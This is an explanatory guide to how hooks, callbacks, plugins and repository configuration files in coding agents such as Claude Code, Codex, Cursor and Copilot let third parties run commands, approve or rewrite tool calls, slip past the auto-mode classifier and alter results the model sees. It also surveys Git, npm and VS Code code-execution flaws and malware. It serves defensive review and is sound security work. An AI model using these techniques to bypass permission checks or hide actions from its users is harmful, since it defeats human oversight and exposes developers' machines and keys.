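# Lifecycle hooks and callbacks in coding agents: how third parties use them to change what an agent does, and what review catches

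## Coding agents, hooks and the people who can set them

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do software work on a real machine. It reads and edits files, runs tests and other commands, and continues until it finishes the task or the programmer interrupts. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. All of them let people attach commands to fixed moments in the agent's work, such as the start of a session or the end of a file edit. Developers mostly use this feature for chores like formatting and logging. But the settings that hold these commands often come from someone else, through a shared repository, an add-on or a software package, and whoever writes them can change what the agent does without relying on the model to follow instructions.

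### What the model proposes and what the harness does

A language model by itself only produces text. The agent harness is the program around it that builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. Anthropic writes in its Claude Code glossary that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it". Everyday usage is looser. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka uses "coding agent" and "coding harness" more or less interchangeably. He adds that, strictly, the agent is the model-driven decision loop and the harness is the software that supplies context, tools and execution. Anyone who reviews settings needs this distinction, because a hook is a setting for the harness and the model may never see it.

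The model and the harness work in a loop. The model proposes an action as a tool call, such as reading a file or running the test suite. The harness checks whether the action is allowed, runs it if so, and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. A single request can set off dozens of actions, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

The harness checks permissions after the model proposes an action and before the action runs. In its manual mode, Claude Code reads files without asking, but it asks for approval before editing a file or running most shell commands. Users and organisations can add rules that allow an action, forbid it or require approval, and the harness checks the rules that forbid actions first. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* stresses that Claude Code, rather than the model, enforces these rules, so an instruction in a prompt affects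 what the model tries to do but not what the harness allows.

The approver no longer has to be a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate classifier model reviews actions in the user's place, and from version 2.1.283 this is the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation describes a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what the agent can touch, and an approval policy that determines when the agent must stop and ask. In each case the approver reviews actions that the agent's model proposed, but a hook can run on the machine without the model proposing it.

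### Events, hooks, callbacks, plugins and MCP servers

A lifecycle event is a moment that the harness detects and can respond to, such as when the agent has just edited a file. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists 33 events for Claude Code, some of which occur once per session, some once per turn and some at every tool call. Cursor's *Hooks* lists 21, including one that fires when the editor opens a folder. That event occurs outside any agent session, so it may fire before anyone has typed a request.

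A lifecycle hook is a setting that ties such an event to a command, which the harness then runs without asking the model. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* gives the usual example, a hook that runs Prettier, a program that tidies the layout of code, on every file the agent edits. The model proposes an edit and the harness makes it. Once the tool call has succeeded, the harness checks the hook's filter, which limits it to file-editing tools, and runs Prettier on the file. On some events the harness also acts on what the command returns, for instance by blocking a tool call. Claude Code hooks can use other things instead of a command, such as a web request or a prompt to another model. Codex runs only commands, according to OpenAI's *Hooks*.

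A callback does a similar job within the harness's own process. A plugin or framework registers a function, and the harness calls it at a lifecycle event. Claude Code plugins can register JavaScript functions this way, and Anthropic calls a plugin that does so a "mod". A harmless mod might only show a notification. Reviewers can find a command hook in a settings file, and it starts a separate process when it runs. To find a callback, they have to look in the plugin's code, and the callback may not start a process at all.

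A plugin is an installable bundle that may contain hooks, commands, instructions and MCP servers. Anthropic's *Extend Claude Code* recommends making one when a second repository needs the same set-up. For example, a team might pack its formatter hook with its style guide and install both in one step. Agents install and update plugins from a catalogue called a plugin marketplace.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. A typical server lets the agent query a team's database. The model decides when to call the tools. But if the server runs on the user's machine, the harness must first start it with a command from the settings, and the model doesn't choose whether that command runs.

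### Why hooks exist

A model that follows an instruction nearly every time is good enough for matters of taste, but not for a rule that must always hold. Anthropic gives the example of a rule against editing the file that holds a project's passwords and keys. A written instruction is only a request to the model, while a hook that blocks the edit enforces the rule. Companies have the same need when they want to log every command or, in an example from OpenAI, scan prompts to stop staff from pasting in access keys.

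Anthropic describes hooks as deterministic. Agentic Software Engineering's *Hooks*, an independent guide that compares Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, says the opposite and advises against relying on them for mandatory policy, because they "fail open": if the script crashes or times out, the agent continues. The two descriptions are compatible if the first refers to starting the command and the second to its effect. When the event occurs and the filter matches, the harness starts the command without leaving the decision to the model, but the command may not achieve its purpose. Cursor lets the action proceed by default when a hook fails, although a setting reverses this. Anthropic acknowledges that in Claude Code, a hook on the file-editing tools doesn't prevent the model from changing the same file with a shell command. OpenAI calls the Codex hook that runs before a tool call "a guardrail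 rather than a complete enforcement boundary".

These gaps hurt defenders more than attackers because a protective hook has to work every time, while a malicious one may only need to run once.

### Who can write a hook

Hooks come from four main places, and different people control each.

| Source | Who can write to it | Whose agent it changes |
| - | - | - |
| User settings, in the home directory | The owner of the account, and any program that runs under it | That person's, in every project |
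| Project settings, in the repository | Anyone who can commit to the repository | That of everyone who works in a copy |
| Plugin | The plugin's publisher, at first release and at each update | That of everyone who has enabled it |
| Managed settings | The organisation's administrators | That of all staff, who cannot override them |

The widest range of people can edit project settings. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), a report for the security company Check Point on flaws in Claude Code that Anthropic has since patched, points out that any contributor with commit access can define hooks that run on every collaborator's machine. Teams share these settings deliberately, so that a new colleague gets the same formatter and checks on the first day. Cursor's cloud agents, which work on a repository from a remote machine, also run the hooks in that repository, but not the ones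 in the user's home directory. GitHub's Copilot has the same split between repository hooks and personal ones, according to GitHub's *What are hooks?*.

Administrators write managed settings through channels that ordinary users do not control. In Cursor, they use device-management software or, for enterprise customers, a web dashboard that sends new hooks to every team member every half hour. Claude Code and Codex have equivalents. Claude Code also has a local settings file for one person's preferences in one project. It tells Git to ignore that file when it saves a setting there, but a repository from elsewhere may still include one.

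Claude Code, Cursor and Codex collect hooks from every source and run all that match, whereas an ordinary setting at a higher level usually replaces the one below it. According to OpenAI, Codex launches matching hooks at the same time, so one cannot prevent another from starting. An organisation that installs its own hook therefore does not remove the hooks that came with a repository or plugin. To block those, administrators need a separate setting, available in Claude Code and Codex, that allows only managed hooks.

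One product can also load another's hooks. Cursor loads hooks from Claude Code's user, project and local settings files, and Cursor's *Third Party Hooks* states that this import is on by default. Cursor supports only some Claude Code events, including session start and the moments before and after a tool call. Even a team that uses only Cursor therefore can't safely skip the Claude Code folder in a review.

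### Why the model cannot refuse a hook

The harness runs a hook's command with the user's privileges, so training the model to refuse or filtering its prompts does not stop the command. Anthropic warns that such a command can modify, delete or read any file the user's account can access. The model may influence whether some events happen, since an after-edit event requires an edit, but it plays no part in starting a session. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested malicious hooks in 1,000 runs across seven harnesses and recorded no run in which the model explicitly blocked the command.

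Repositories and plugins that contain hooks can also contain instruction files and skills, which work only if the model follows them. Much safety work on language models concerns what a model agrees to do, so it is relevant to both. An instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, holds a project's conventions in plain language, and Claude Code adds its text to the conversation at the start of each session. A skill is a written procedure that the harness loads when the user calls for it or the model judges it relevant. According to Agentic Software Engineering, a lifecycle event triggers a hook, while the agent's own conclusions trigger a skill.

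A hostile instruction file is still dangerous because it may lead the model to take a harmful action. However, the model has to propose the action first, and it may decline to do so, or the permission system may block it. A reviewer can therefore judge an instruction file by what the model might do with it, but has to review a hook as a program that will run.

A file's name does not reliably show whether the file contains only advice or also commands. In Claude Code, a skill file can define hooks in the settings block at its top, and once someone invokes the skill, those hooks stay active for the rest of the session. The definition of a subagent, a helper agent to which the main one delegates a task, can also include hooks, which stay active while the subagent runs.

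### Who can change this agent, and who would notice?

A reviewer has to answer both halves of that question for any set-up, and the second is usually harder because hooks can run without the user noticing. According to Anthropic, Claude Code shows nothing in the conversation when the formatter hook succeeds, and a hook that returns no text adds nothing to what the model reads.

The colleague who reviews the commit is best placed to notice a change to project settings. Donenfeld and Vanunu doubt that this colleague looks closely. They argue that developers regard configuration as metadata and rarely give it the scrutiny that application code gets. They base this on experience rather than measurement, but it fits how the files appear in review, as a few lines of settings beside a large change to the code.

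Coding agents differ in how they check hooks. Codex requires the user to review and trust each hook that does not come from an administrator. It stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the hook's exact definition, and if the definition changes, it skips the hook until the user trusts it again. Cursor loads project hooks automatically once the user has trusted the workspace, and reloads the hooks file when it changes. The same change to a repository's hooks can therefore produce a warning for a developer using Codex and run without one for a colleague using Cursor.

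User settings probably get the least scrutiny. They are stored outside the project's repository, so colleagues don't see them in code review, yet they apply to every project the user opens. Claude Code and Codex users can list the active hooks at any time, but someone who has never written a hook has little reason to look.

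## Reading a hook to see what it changes

A list of active hooks gives each hook's event, its command, and usually a filter. To judge a hook, a reviewer also needs to know what data the harness passes to the command at that event and what the harness does with the command's output. Claude Code adds plain text from a session-start hook to the model's context, but it writes the same text from a hook that runs before a tool call only to a debug log.

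### One task, event by event

At each event, Claude Code passes the hook structured data. According to Anthropic, the common fields include a session identifier, the current directory and the path of the file that stores the conversation. A hook that returns nothing can therefore still read most of what the developer and the model have written. It also inherits nearly all the environment variables of the program that started it, and many developers keep access keys in those variables.

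Session start comes first, and its data show whether the session is new, resumed or following compaction, in which the harness summarises a long conversation to free space. Because compaction counts as a session start, the hook may run several times while the developer works on one test. One harmless use, which Anthropic suggests, is to repeat the project's conventions after each compaction in case the summary left them out. The hook can't stop the session, but any plain text it prints reaches the model before its first response.

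A session-start hook in Claude Code can also install a skill and have the harness load it at once. In a run without a user present, it can supply the first user message. It can also write to a file whose contents Claude Code executes as shell code before every later Bash command in the session. That file deserves a reviewer's attention, because a hook that finished in the first second may still affect a test run an hour later. Copilot accepts only added text from commands run at session start, but GitHub also provides prompt hooks, which submit text at the start of a new interactive session as if the user had typed it.

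Next the developer submits the request, and the hook receives the full prompt, including any pasted material. In Claude Code the hook can add text or block the prompt, but it can't replace the prompt. A blocked prompt never reaches the model, but its text, including any pasted key the hook caught, can remain on disk in the transcript and prompt history. The submission event also fires for prompts that nobody typed, such as scheduled tasks and reports from background subagents. Copilot discards whatever a command hook returns at submission. At a later event, however, a hook can replace the version of the prompt that the model reads, while the timeline still displays what the developer typed.

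The model now proposes to run the test suite, and the harness passes the hook the tool's name and its full arguments, in this case the shell command. A Claude Code hook can allow the call, deny it or have the harness ask the user, and it can replace the arguments. In runs without a user present, it can also postpone the call. If several hooks disagree, a denial takes precedence. If a hook allows the call, the harness usually skips the permission prompt, but it still checks the call, with any replaced arguments, against the rules that forbid an action or require a prompt.

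Claude Code has a separate event for when it is about to ask the user for permission. A hook on that event can answer for the user and also change the permissions, for example by adding a rule that allows the command from now on. The hook also sets where Claude Code saves that rule, which can be the user's own settings file. Removing the hook later doesn't remove the rule, so a reviewer has to look for both.

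In Codex, a hook that runs before a tool call can deny or rewrite the call but can't send it to the user for approval. If the hook tries to, Codex marks it as failed and continues with the call, according to OpenAI. Codex hooks can approve actions at a permission-request event, as Claude Code hooks can, but Codex hooks can't rewrite the action or change permissions at that event.

The test then fails, as the developer expected. Claude Code has separate events for successful and failed tool calls, so a hook for successful calls doesn't run here. A hook for failed calls receives the error and can add text next to it. Codex runs its after-tool hook for shell commands even when they end in an error. A reviewer who reads "after a tool call" in a settings file therefore needs to know which agent will load the file.

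The model repairs the code and reruns the test, which passes. A hook for successful calls receives the arguments and the result. It can add text, and in Claude Code and Copilot it can also replace the result before the model reads it. In Claude Code, the hook can also return a short note for the classifier that reviews actions in auto mode. The classifier treats the note as unverified if the hook comes from a settings file or a plugin.

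Finally, the stop event fires when the model reports that it has finished. The hook receives the model's closing message and can keep the turn from ending, and the reason it gives becomes the model's next instruction. Teams use this to make the agent run the full test suite before it reports success. To prevent endless loops, Claude Code ends the turn after a hook has continued it eight times in a row. But according to Anthropic, the count resets whenever the model calls a tool, so the limit won't stop a hook that gives the model new work each time. Copilot also has a limit of eight, and in its cloud version the extra turns use up the job's time allowance.

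### Four kinds of effect, on screen and in the logs

A hook can affect a session in four ways. It can run a command on the machine, add text to what the model reads, decide whether an action goes ahead or alter it, or change or hide a result. Many hooks do more than one. The four ways differ in how much a user could notice and in what an investigator could find afterwards.

A command hook runs a command regardless of what it returns. When the command succeeds, Claude Code usually shows nothing and records the output in the debug log, which the user has to switch on. On some events, it shows a notice when a hook fails, so users are more likely to notice a broken hook than a working one. A command need not print which files it read or which servers it contacted, so an investigator needs records from the operating system or the network to find out.

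Some hooks send the event's data to a web address instead of running a local command. The repository then contains no script to read, and whoever runs the server can change its responses without touching the repository. A reviewer can tell what data leaves the machine and what kinds of response the harness will accept, but not what the server will do. GitHub requires an encrypted connection for such hooks on the two events where the response can grant permissions, which protects the response in transit but doesn't identify the server's owner.

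Text added by a hook leaves a better record. Claude Code inserts it into the conversation without showing it as a chat message, but saves it in the session's transcript file. When someone resumes the session, the harness replays the saved text from earlier turns instead of running those hooks again. An investigator can therefore see the text the model received, even if the hook has since changed.

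The effect of added text depends on the model, as it does with an instruction file. Anthropic notes that text that looks like an outside system command can trigger Claude's defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in data). Claude then shows the text to the user instead of using it as context. This helps, but it depends on the wording and the model's judgement, so a reviewer still has to read what the hook adds. Very long additions also need checking, because above 10,000 characters Claude Code gives the model only a preview and the path of a file that holds the rest.

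A hook's permission decision is much harder to spot when it approves a call than when it blocks one. When a hook denies a call, the model receives the reason. When it has the harness ask the user, the prompt's label shows whether the hook came from settings, a skill or a named plugin. When it approves a call, no prompt appears and Claude Code writes the reason only to the debug log, so the user would have to notice that a prompt was missing.

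Similarly, when a hook alters a call's arguments, the user sees the new version if the hook also requests a prompt, but not if it approves the call. In auto mode, the classifier reviews the arguments that the model wrote, and Claude Code can refuse a call that a hook changed after that review. However, in terminal and VS Code sessions that connect directly to its API, Anthropic exempts most changes that command hooks from settings files or plugins make to shell commands and file edits. A reviewer therefore shouldn't assume that the classifier saw the command that ran.

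A hook that changes a result can mislead either the model or the user. If a hook replaces a tool's output, the model continues from the replacement. A hook that removes passwords from test output works this way, and so would one that removed an error message. If the organisation collects telemetry, it still has the original output, because Claude Code records it before the hook runs.

A different event lets a hook replace the model's messages as they appear on screen, for example to hide internal server names. Only the user sees the substitute; the model and the transcript keep the original. With Copilot's prompt replacement, the session history stores the replacement while the timeline displays the original. No single log covers all of these cases, so an investigator who suspects a changed result has to compare at least two records.

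### How the vendors' designs differ

The table compares three agents. The entries for Codex describe its hooks as of May 2026, and the others as of November 2026.

| Agent | Events | Where settings live | Can a hook approve an action? | Does a new hook need its own approval? |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Claude Code | 33 | User, project, local and managed settings; plugins; skill and subagent files | Yes, but rules that forbid the action or require a prompt still apply | No, trust in the folder covers it |
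| Codex | 10 | A hooks file or the main configuration file, in the home directory or the repository; plugins; managed settings | Yes, when Codex is about to ask the user | Yes, and again after each change, unless an administrator set it |
| GitHub Copilot | 14, fewer in the cloud | Repository, home directory, plugins, and a policy directory for administrators | Yes, and in the command-line version it can do so before the permission rules run | GitHub describes trust in the folder, but no approval for each hook |

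Cursor resembles Claude Code in the last column, since trust in the workspace covers its project hooks.

A hook's approval has different effects in different agents. In Claude Code, a rule that forbids a command still blocks it after a hook has approved it. In the command-line version of Copilot, the permission-request event fires before the permission rules are checked, and a hook's approval at that point skips them. GitHub makes an exception for requests to leave the sandbox, which the user must always confirm.

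The agents also differ in how they resolve disagreements between hooks. In Codex and Claude Code, a single denial overrides any approvals, and Copilot applies the same rule at its event before a tool call. But at Copilot's permission-request event, answers from later hooks override earlier ones, and Copilot loads administrators' hooks first and plugins' hooks last. If the hooks run in that order, a plugin's approval could replace an administrator's denial. An administrator can avoid this by putting the denial on the event before the tool call.

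Agentic Software Engineering points out that a team has to maintain a separate version of its hooks for each coding agent. Copilot and Cursor reduce that work by reading Claude Code's project and local settings files in a repository. Copilot also accepts Claude Code's event names.

The same filter can behave differently in different agents. In Claude Code, a filter that contains pattern characters matches any part of a tool's name, so one meant for the file-editing tool may also match the notebook-editing tool. Copilot uses either its own rules, which require a filter to match the whole name, or Claude Code's rules, depending on how the event's name is capitalised. Claude Code and Codex both ignore a filter on an event that doesn't support one, such as stop, so the hook runs every time even though it looks restricted in the settings.

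### Callbacks inside the agent's process

Besides the callbacks that plugins register, such as Claude Code's mods, an application that embeds an agent through a software development kit (SDK) can have its own callbacks. For example, a company might build an internal support tool around an agent and use its own functions to decide which actions to allow.

Vendors give SDK callbacks more authority than hooks in settings files. In Copilot, only an SDK callback can replace the user's prompt at submission. In Claude Code, an SDK callback can pass the auto-mode classifier a statement from the user, which the classifier may treat as the user's consent. It never treats a note from a settings-file hook that way. Claude Code also blocks a tool call when an SDK callback times out, but by default lets the call proceed when a command hook times out. These choices make sense if the application's developer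 already controls the session, but a reviewer who reads only settings files may miss the most powerful hooks.

Editor extensions can include callbacks too. The VS Code extension for Claude Code receives permission requests through an SDK callback. Any permission-request hooks run at the same time, and the harness uses whichever decision arrives first. Someone who audits only the hooks therefore misses the callback, which can also approve requests.

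A callback is also harder to read than a one-line command. The settings entry for a command hook puts the event, the filter and the command in one place. With a callback, the reviewer must find where the program registers the function, then follow the function through the rest of the code. The registration may depend on a condition that holds only on some machines.

It also helps that a command hook runs as a separate process. It receives structured data and returns text or structured data, so a reviewer can run the script on its own with sample input and inspect the output. A callback may use other parts of the program's memory, so testing it on its own is less informative. A mod in Claude Code can also draw in the interface, while command hooks on macOS and Linux can't write directly to Claude Code's terminal.

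The difference is smaller when the command is long or calls other programs. A one-line hook that runs a thousand-line script is no easier to review than a thousand-line callback, although the reviewer at least knows where to begin.

### Reading one hook from start to finish

Anthropic's reference includes an example hook that runs a test script in the background each time the model writes a file. If a colleague adds this hook to the project settings, a reviewer can start with Claude Code's hooks menu, which shows the full command and the file that defines it.

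The reviewer reads the event first. The hook runs after a successful tool call, so it can't prevent the file from being written. A hook at this event can normally replace the tool's result, but this one runs in the background, and Claude Code doesn't let background hooks block actions or rewrite results. The reviewer notes that this hook can only run a command and add text. If a later commit removed the background setting, that note would no longer be true.

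The filter matches the tool that creates or overwrites files. It doesn't cover the tool that edits part of an existing file, or a shell command that changes one. A repair to a few lines of code would probably use the editing tool, so the hook might never run during the task it was meant for. The reviewer mentions this to the colleague as a fault rather than a danger.

The command is the path of a script in the repository. If the settings list the arguments separately, Claude Code starts the program directly. Otherwise it passes the whole line to a shell, which can run several commands from one line, so the reviewer has to read all of it. The path begins with a placeholder for the project's root directory. When the agent moves into a worktree (a second working copy of the same repository), the placeholder still points to the original copy, so the script that runs may differ from the one in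 the branch under review.

The script is short. It calls the project's test command, which is defined in another file and loads a configuration file and the tests. Editing any of these files can change what runs on the developer's machine without changing the hook. Datadog Security Labs observed that Codex's separate approval doesn't prevent this, because the user reviews the hook's exact definition and not the contents of the files it refers to. The added risk here is modest because developers run these tests anyway, but the hook runs them automatically, even on a branch the developer has just downloaded and not yet read.

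Last, the reviewer looks at what the script returns. Claude Code delivers the message to the model on the next turn and doesn't show it to the user. If the script returns only "passed" or "failed", the message can't carry much. If it copies the tests' output, anyone who can write a test can put text in front of the model. The reviewer asks for the short version and then writes down what the hook allows:

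After Claude Code creates or overwrites a file, this hook runs the project's tests with the developer's privileges and reports to the model whether they passed. It cannot approve, deny or alter a tool call. Anyone who can edit the script, the test command, its configuration or the tests can change what runs.

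## Listing every file that can start a command

Claude Code's hooks menu shows only Claude Code's hooks. Git, package managers and code editors also run commands at set moments, from files that a repository can supply or that a program can write to the home directory. A reviewer needs a list of all these files and the action that triggers each one's commands, such as opening the folder, installing dependencies, making a commit or starting an agent session. Reviewers can also use the list to see which actions to avoid until they have finished reading.

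### Why a clone leaves Git hooks behind

A Git hook is a script that Git, the version-control program, runs at events such as commit or checkout. Many teams use one to run quick checks before each commit. Git keeps hooks in a hidden folder called .git, along with the repository's history and its Git configuration. When someone clones a repository, Git copies the history but not the hooks or the configuration. According to Git's documentation, hooks and configuration can both make Git run arbitrary shell commands, so leaving them out makes it generally safe to clone an untrusted repository and look through its history.

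The rule is inconvenient for teams, who can't share a hook by committing it to the .git folder. Tools such as Husky, pre-commit and Lefthook work around this, as dsebastien points out in *Git 2.54*. They keep the hooks, or a description of them, among the project's ordinary files. The hooks then have to be switched on in each copy, which JavaScript projects often do with a script that runs at install. *Propose project configured hooks*, a design document that Git developers discussed on their mailing list, would have let projects supply hooks that each user accepts. It argued that developers will probably build the project anyway and so run its code. That is true of most contributors, but a reviewer may only want to read the code.

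Since version 2.54, released in April 2026, Git has also accepted hooks defined in its configuration files. According to Linuxiac's *Git 2.54 Released With New git history Command*, these hooks can be set for one repository, one user or the whole machine. Cloning a repository still doesn't copy its configuration. But a hook in a user's Git configuration file, in their home directory, runs in every repository that person works on, so the file belongs on the list.

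### Flaws that broke the rule

Bugs in Git have broken this rule several times. Three recent ones let a malicious repository run code on the machine of anyone who cloned it recursively, meaning together with its submodules (other repositories that it includes).

CVE-2024-32002 affected Git on Windows and macOS. According to GitHub's *Securing Git* (2024), Git could run a hook supplied by the repository during cloning, before the user had a chance to read it. GitHub rated the flaw critical and mentioned no attacks that used it. Schindelin's *git: 5 vulnerabilities fixed* (2024) announced on 14 May 2024 that the flaw was fixed in Git 2.45.1 and in updates to six older versions.

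Attackers did exploit the next flaw, CVE-2025-48384, which let a submodule's hook run after checkout. GitHub's *Git security vulnerabilities announced* recommends Git 2.50.1, and the Git project also patched seven older versions. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-48384*, shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 August 2025. The vulnerability database GCVE lists CISA's patching deadline as 15 September.

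The most recent flaw is CVE-2026-111760. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Git fixes six vulnerabilities, including code execution during recursive clones* that Git 2.56.1 and updates to six older versions fix it. According to the CIRCL record, attackers would have to host the repository themselves, since the flaw doesn't work from an ordinary hosting site. CISA's assessment of 16 November 2026 listed no exploitation.

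Schindelin, who wrote many of the repairs, later described the pattern in *clone: drop the protections where hooks aren't run*, which lists CVE-2024-32002 and five earlier flaws that should have been minor. They became serious because a clone that wrote a file to the wrong place could install a hook, which Git then ran. In 2024 he added a safeguard to stop Git from running hooks that appear during a clone, but removed it after GitHub warned that the new protections made clones fail in projects that use Git LFS, an extension for large files.

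Reviewers can avoid most of this risk by updating Git and cloning without submodules, which GitHub also advised in 2025 for people who couldn't update immediately. But updating Git may not protect every tool, because some bundle their own copy and others use a separate implementation. NVD, the US vulnerability database, records that Dulwich, a Python implementation of Git, had no equivalent of the 2024 fixes until version 1.2.5. In gitoxide, a Rust implementation, the file that lists a project's submodules could specify a command that later ran during an update, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-40034* (2026). Cloning copies that file, so the file needs an entry on the list.

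### Git settings that name a program, and agents that run Git

Git's configuration can name programs for Git to run, such as the editor for commit messages. One setting, core.fsmonitor, names a command that tells Git which files have changed, and Git runs it during routine operations such as `git status`. An archive of a whole repository folder includes the repository's configuration and hooks. Git developer King wrote in 2020 that it is "absolutely not safe" to run Git commands in an untrusted repository received this way. GitHub repeated the warning for .zip files in 2024 and added that users can get a clean copy by cloning the unpacked folder, as long as their Git has that year's fixes.

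Coding agents make this harder to avoid because they run Git on their own. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) found that Claude Code does so at start-up to gather context, without waiting for the model. In September 2026 Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security published GitSpawn, a set of eight flaws in seven agents, including Claude Code and Codex. Each flaw allowed a command in the repository's configuration to run when the agent used Git. According to the security company grith, four of the eight had no fix on the day of publication. OSV's *CVE-2026-71963* (2026) records that in one agent, Hermes, the command ran once the user had opened the repository and sent any message, and that it could read the keys to the user's AI accounts.

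As with hooks, the permission system had no tool call to check. Git started these commands, so an investigator who looks only at programs the agent started directly will miss them.

Since 2022, Git has refused by default to work in a repository that belongs to a different user account. grith tested this safeguard and found that it doesn't cover GitSpawn, presumably because files unpacked from an archive belong to the person who unpacks them. Blake (2026), in *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack*, passes on Manifold's advice to inspect the repository's Git configuration. A reviewer who receives a repository as an archive should do this before anything else, using a plain text viewer.

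Even a cloned repository can contain Git hooks if a second repository's Git data sits among its ordinary files. In Cursor versions before 2.5, the agent could trigger such a hook during a routine operation like a checkout (CVE-2026-26268). Cursor fixed this in February 2026, two months before the researchers published the details, according to Claw Times. Longform.social reported that one of the researchers, Levkovich, said the underlying Git behaviour was well documented and the new part was an agent deciding to run Git by itself. A reviewer should therefore look for Git data in every folder of the repository, not only the top one.

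Datadog Security Labs also got Claude Code to run a program from the repository with no hook and no unusual Git configuration. Project settings can set environment variables, and some of these determine which program starts when Claude Code calls Git. Others affect Python, Node.js or the shell similarly. Any program can define its own variables with such effects, so Datadog Security Labs considers any blocklist of variable names incomplete. The reviewer should list each settings file that sets environment variables, even if it contains no command.

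### Install scripts

An install script is a command that a package manager runs when it installs a package. Many packages use one to compile parts written in C or C++ for the user's machine, or to download a compiled version. For most of its history, npm, the main package manager for JavaScript, ran these scripts automatically. Durnas notes in *npm v12 delivers one of the biggest security improvements in years* that npm did this for any package in the dependency tree, including packages the developer never chose.

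The Shai-Hulud worm exploited npm's install scripts in 2025. Its script stole npm access tokens from the machines where it ran and used them to publish infected versions of the victims' own packages. Installing an infected package was enough to run the script, even if the developer never used the package. JFrog's *npm v12’s Biggest Security Change* compares the main npm campaigns of 2025 and 2026 and finds that their victims and payloads differed, but all of them relied on npm running scripts during installation.

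npm changed this default in version 12, which came out in July 2026. It now runs a dependency's install script only if the project has approved it, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). It also refuses, unless told otherwise, to fetch dependencies from Git repositories or from web addresses outside the registry. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains the restriction on Git. A dependency fetched that way could replace the Git program that npm calls, and so run code even when the user had switched install scripts off.

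pnpm, an alternative to npm, made the same decision in January 2025, according to the technical blogger Robert. Since April 2026 it has also waited 24 hours before it installs a newly published version, which gives others time to notice an infected one. npm has offered a similar delay since February 2026 but leaves it off by default.

The new defaults shorten the reviewer's list but don't remove npm from it. The project's own install scripts still run, so anyone who can edit package.json, the file that describes a JavaScript project, can add a command that runs on every colleague's machine. The same file holds the approvals, so a change of about one line can let a third-party program run at install. Reviewers also need to know which version of npm the team uses, since older versions run unapproved scripts, some with a warning and some without.

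npm's documentation states that the install command silently skips a script without an approval. If a library then fails because its compiled part is missing, a developer in a hurry may approve every waiting script at once, which npm allows with a single option. And blocking the install script doesn't make a malicious package safe, because its code can still run when the project loads the library, for example during tests.

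### Editor tasks and agent settings

In VS Code, a repository can include a tasks file that defines commands such as "build the project", and the editor can run these automatically when someone opens the folder. OpenSourceMalware's *How malware abuses npm lifecycle scripts and VS Code tasks* describes the harmless use, setting up a complicated project for a new contributor. It argues, as Donenfeld and Vanunu do, that reviewers tend to skip such files as "just configuration".

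Techzine's *Misuse of VS Code tasks poses risk to developers* reports that researchers at the security company Jamf found repositories that used such tasks to install malware. VS Code worked as designed in these cases. It asks whether the user trusts the folder and warns about commands that start automatically. But Techzine, as quoted by Briefly, doubts that this helps much, because the dialog's design encourages users to continue and an earlier decision to trust a folder can extend to new subfolders. Microsoft has described a campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust a project, after which VS Code ran a task from it.

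A repository can also include a file that describes a development container, an isolated environment with its own software, so that every contributor works with the same tools. The file can include commands to run when the editor creates or starts the container. Most of them run inside the container, but one kind runs beforehand on the developer's own machine, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that the container confines every command in the file.

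The reviewer should list both the hooks and the MCP configuration in the agent settings, and should search the home directory separately. Tenable's *Your AI agent’s config is now the payload* (2026) describes malware that searches home directories for the settings of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and other agents and adds a hook to each. The malware leaves existing hooks in place, so the developer's own automation keeps working and doesn't reveal the change.

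### An inventory of files, triggers and prompts

The first seven rows of the table list the files covered in *Config Files That Run Code*, which the security company SafeDep published in June 2026. The Miasma worm used all seven to start the same program. The other rows list the files discussed above. The third column shows whether the user has to answer a question before the command can run.

| File | What sets it off | Does a prompt appear? | Do usual dependency scanners read it? |
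| - | - | - | - |
| Claude Code project settings (.claude/settings.json) | Session start, tool calls and other agent events | Yes, once for the folder | No |
| Gemini CLI project settings (.gemini/settings.json) | Session start and other agent events | Usually, once for the folder | No |
| Cursor rules (.cursor/rules) | The agent reads the text and follows it | Only if the agent's permission rules require one | No |
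| VS Code tasks (.vscode/tasks.json) | Opening the folder | Yes, once for the folder | No |
| package.json (JavaScript) | Install; running the tests | No for the project's own scripts; npm 12 requires approval for those of dependencies | Only the list of dependencies |
| composer.json (PHP) | Install or update | No | Only the list of dependencies |
| Gemfile (Ruby) | Install, and other commands that load the file | No | Only the list of dependencies |
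| Cursor hooks (.cursor/hooks.json) | Opening the folder and agent events | Yes, once for the workspace | No |
| Codex project settings (.codex) | Session start and other agent events | Yes, for the folder and again for each hook | No |
| Development container (.devcontainer) | Creating or starting the container | Usually, when the editor offers to open it | No |
| Git hooks and configuration (.git) | Git commands, including those an agent runs | Not from Git | No |
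| Agent settings in the home directory | Agent events in every project | Codex asks about each hook, Claude Code doesn't | No |
| Git configuration and shell start-up files in the home directory | Git commands in every repository; opening a terminal | No | No |

SafeDep includes the Cursor rules, which are an instruction file, because an agent with shell access may act on the text. It lists nothing else for Cursor, so a reviewer who relied on its entry would miss Cursor's hooks file and the Claude Code settings that Cursor imports.

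A "yes" in the third column describes what the vendor intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports a flaw, since repaired, that let Cursor's command-line agent run a repository's commands before asking whether the user trusted the repository.

The last column shows why a clean result from a dependency scanner is little evidence that these files are safe. These scanners compare the packages a project uses with lists of known vulnerable or malicious ones. SafeDep, which sells a scanner, acknowledges that no dependency scan fully covers editor and agent settings yet. SafeDep's scanner also reads GitHub's workflow files, which specify what GitHub runs on its servers when someone pushes a change.

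SafeDep and Datadog Security Labs offer text searches that find common triggers without opening the project in an editor. These searches save time, but they find only the terms they are written to match. Datadog Security Labs advises treating each result as a place to investigate, following any reference to another file, and not taking an empty result as proof that a repository is safe.

### The list for one repository

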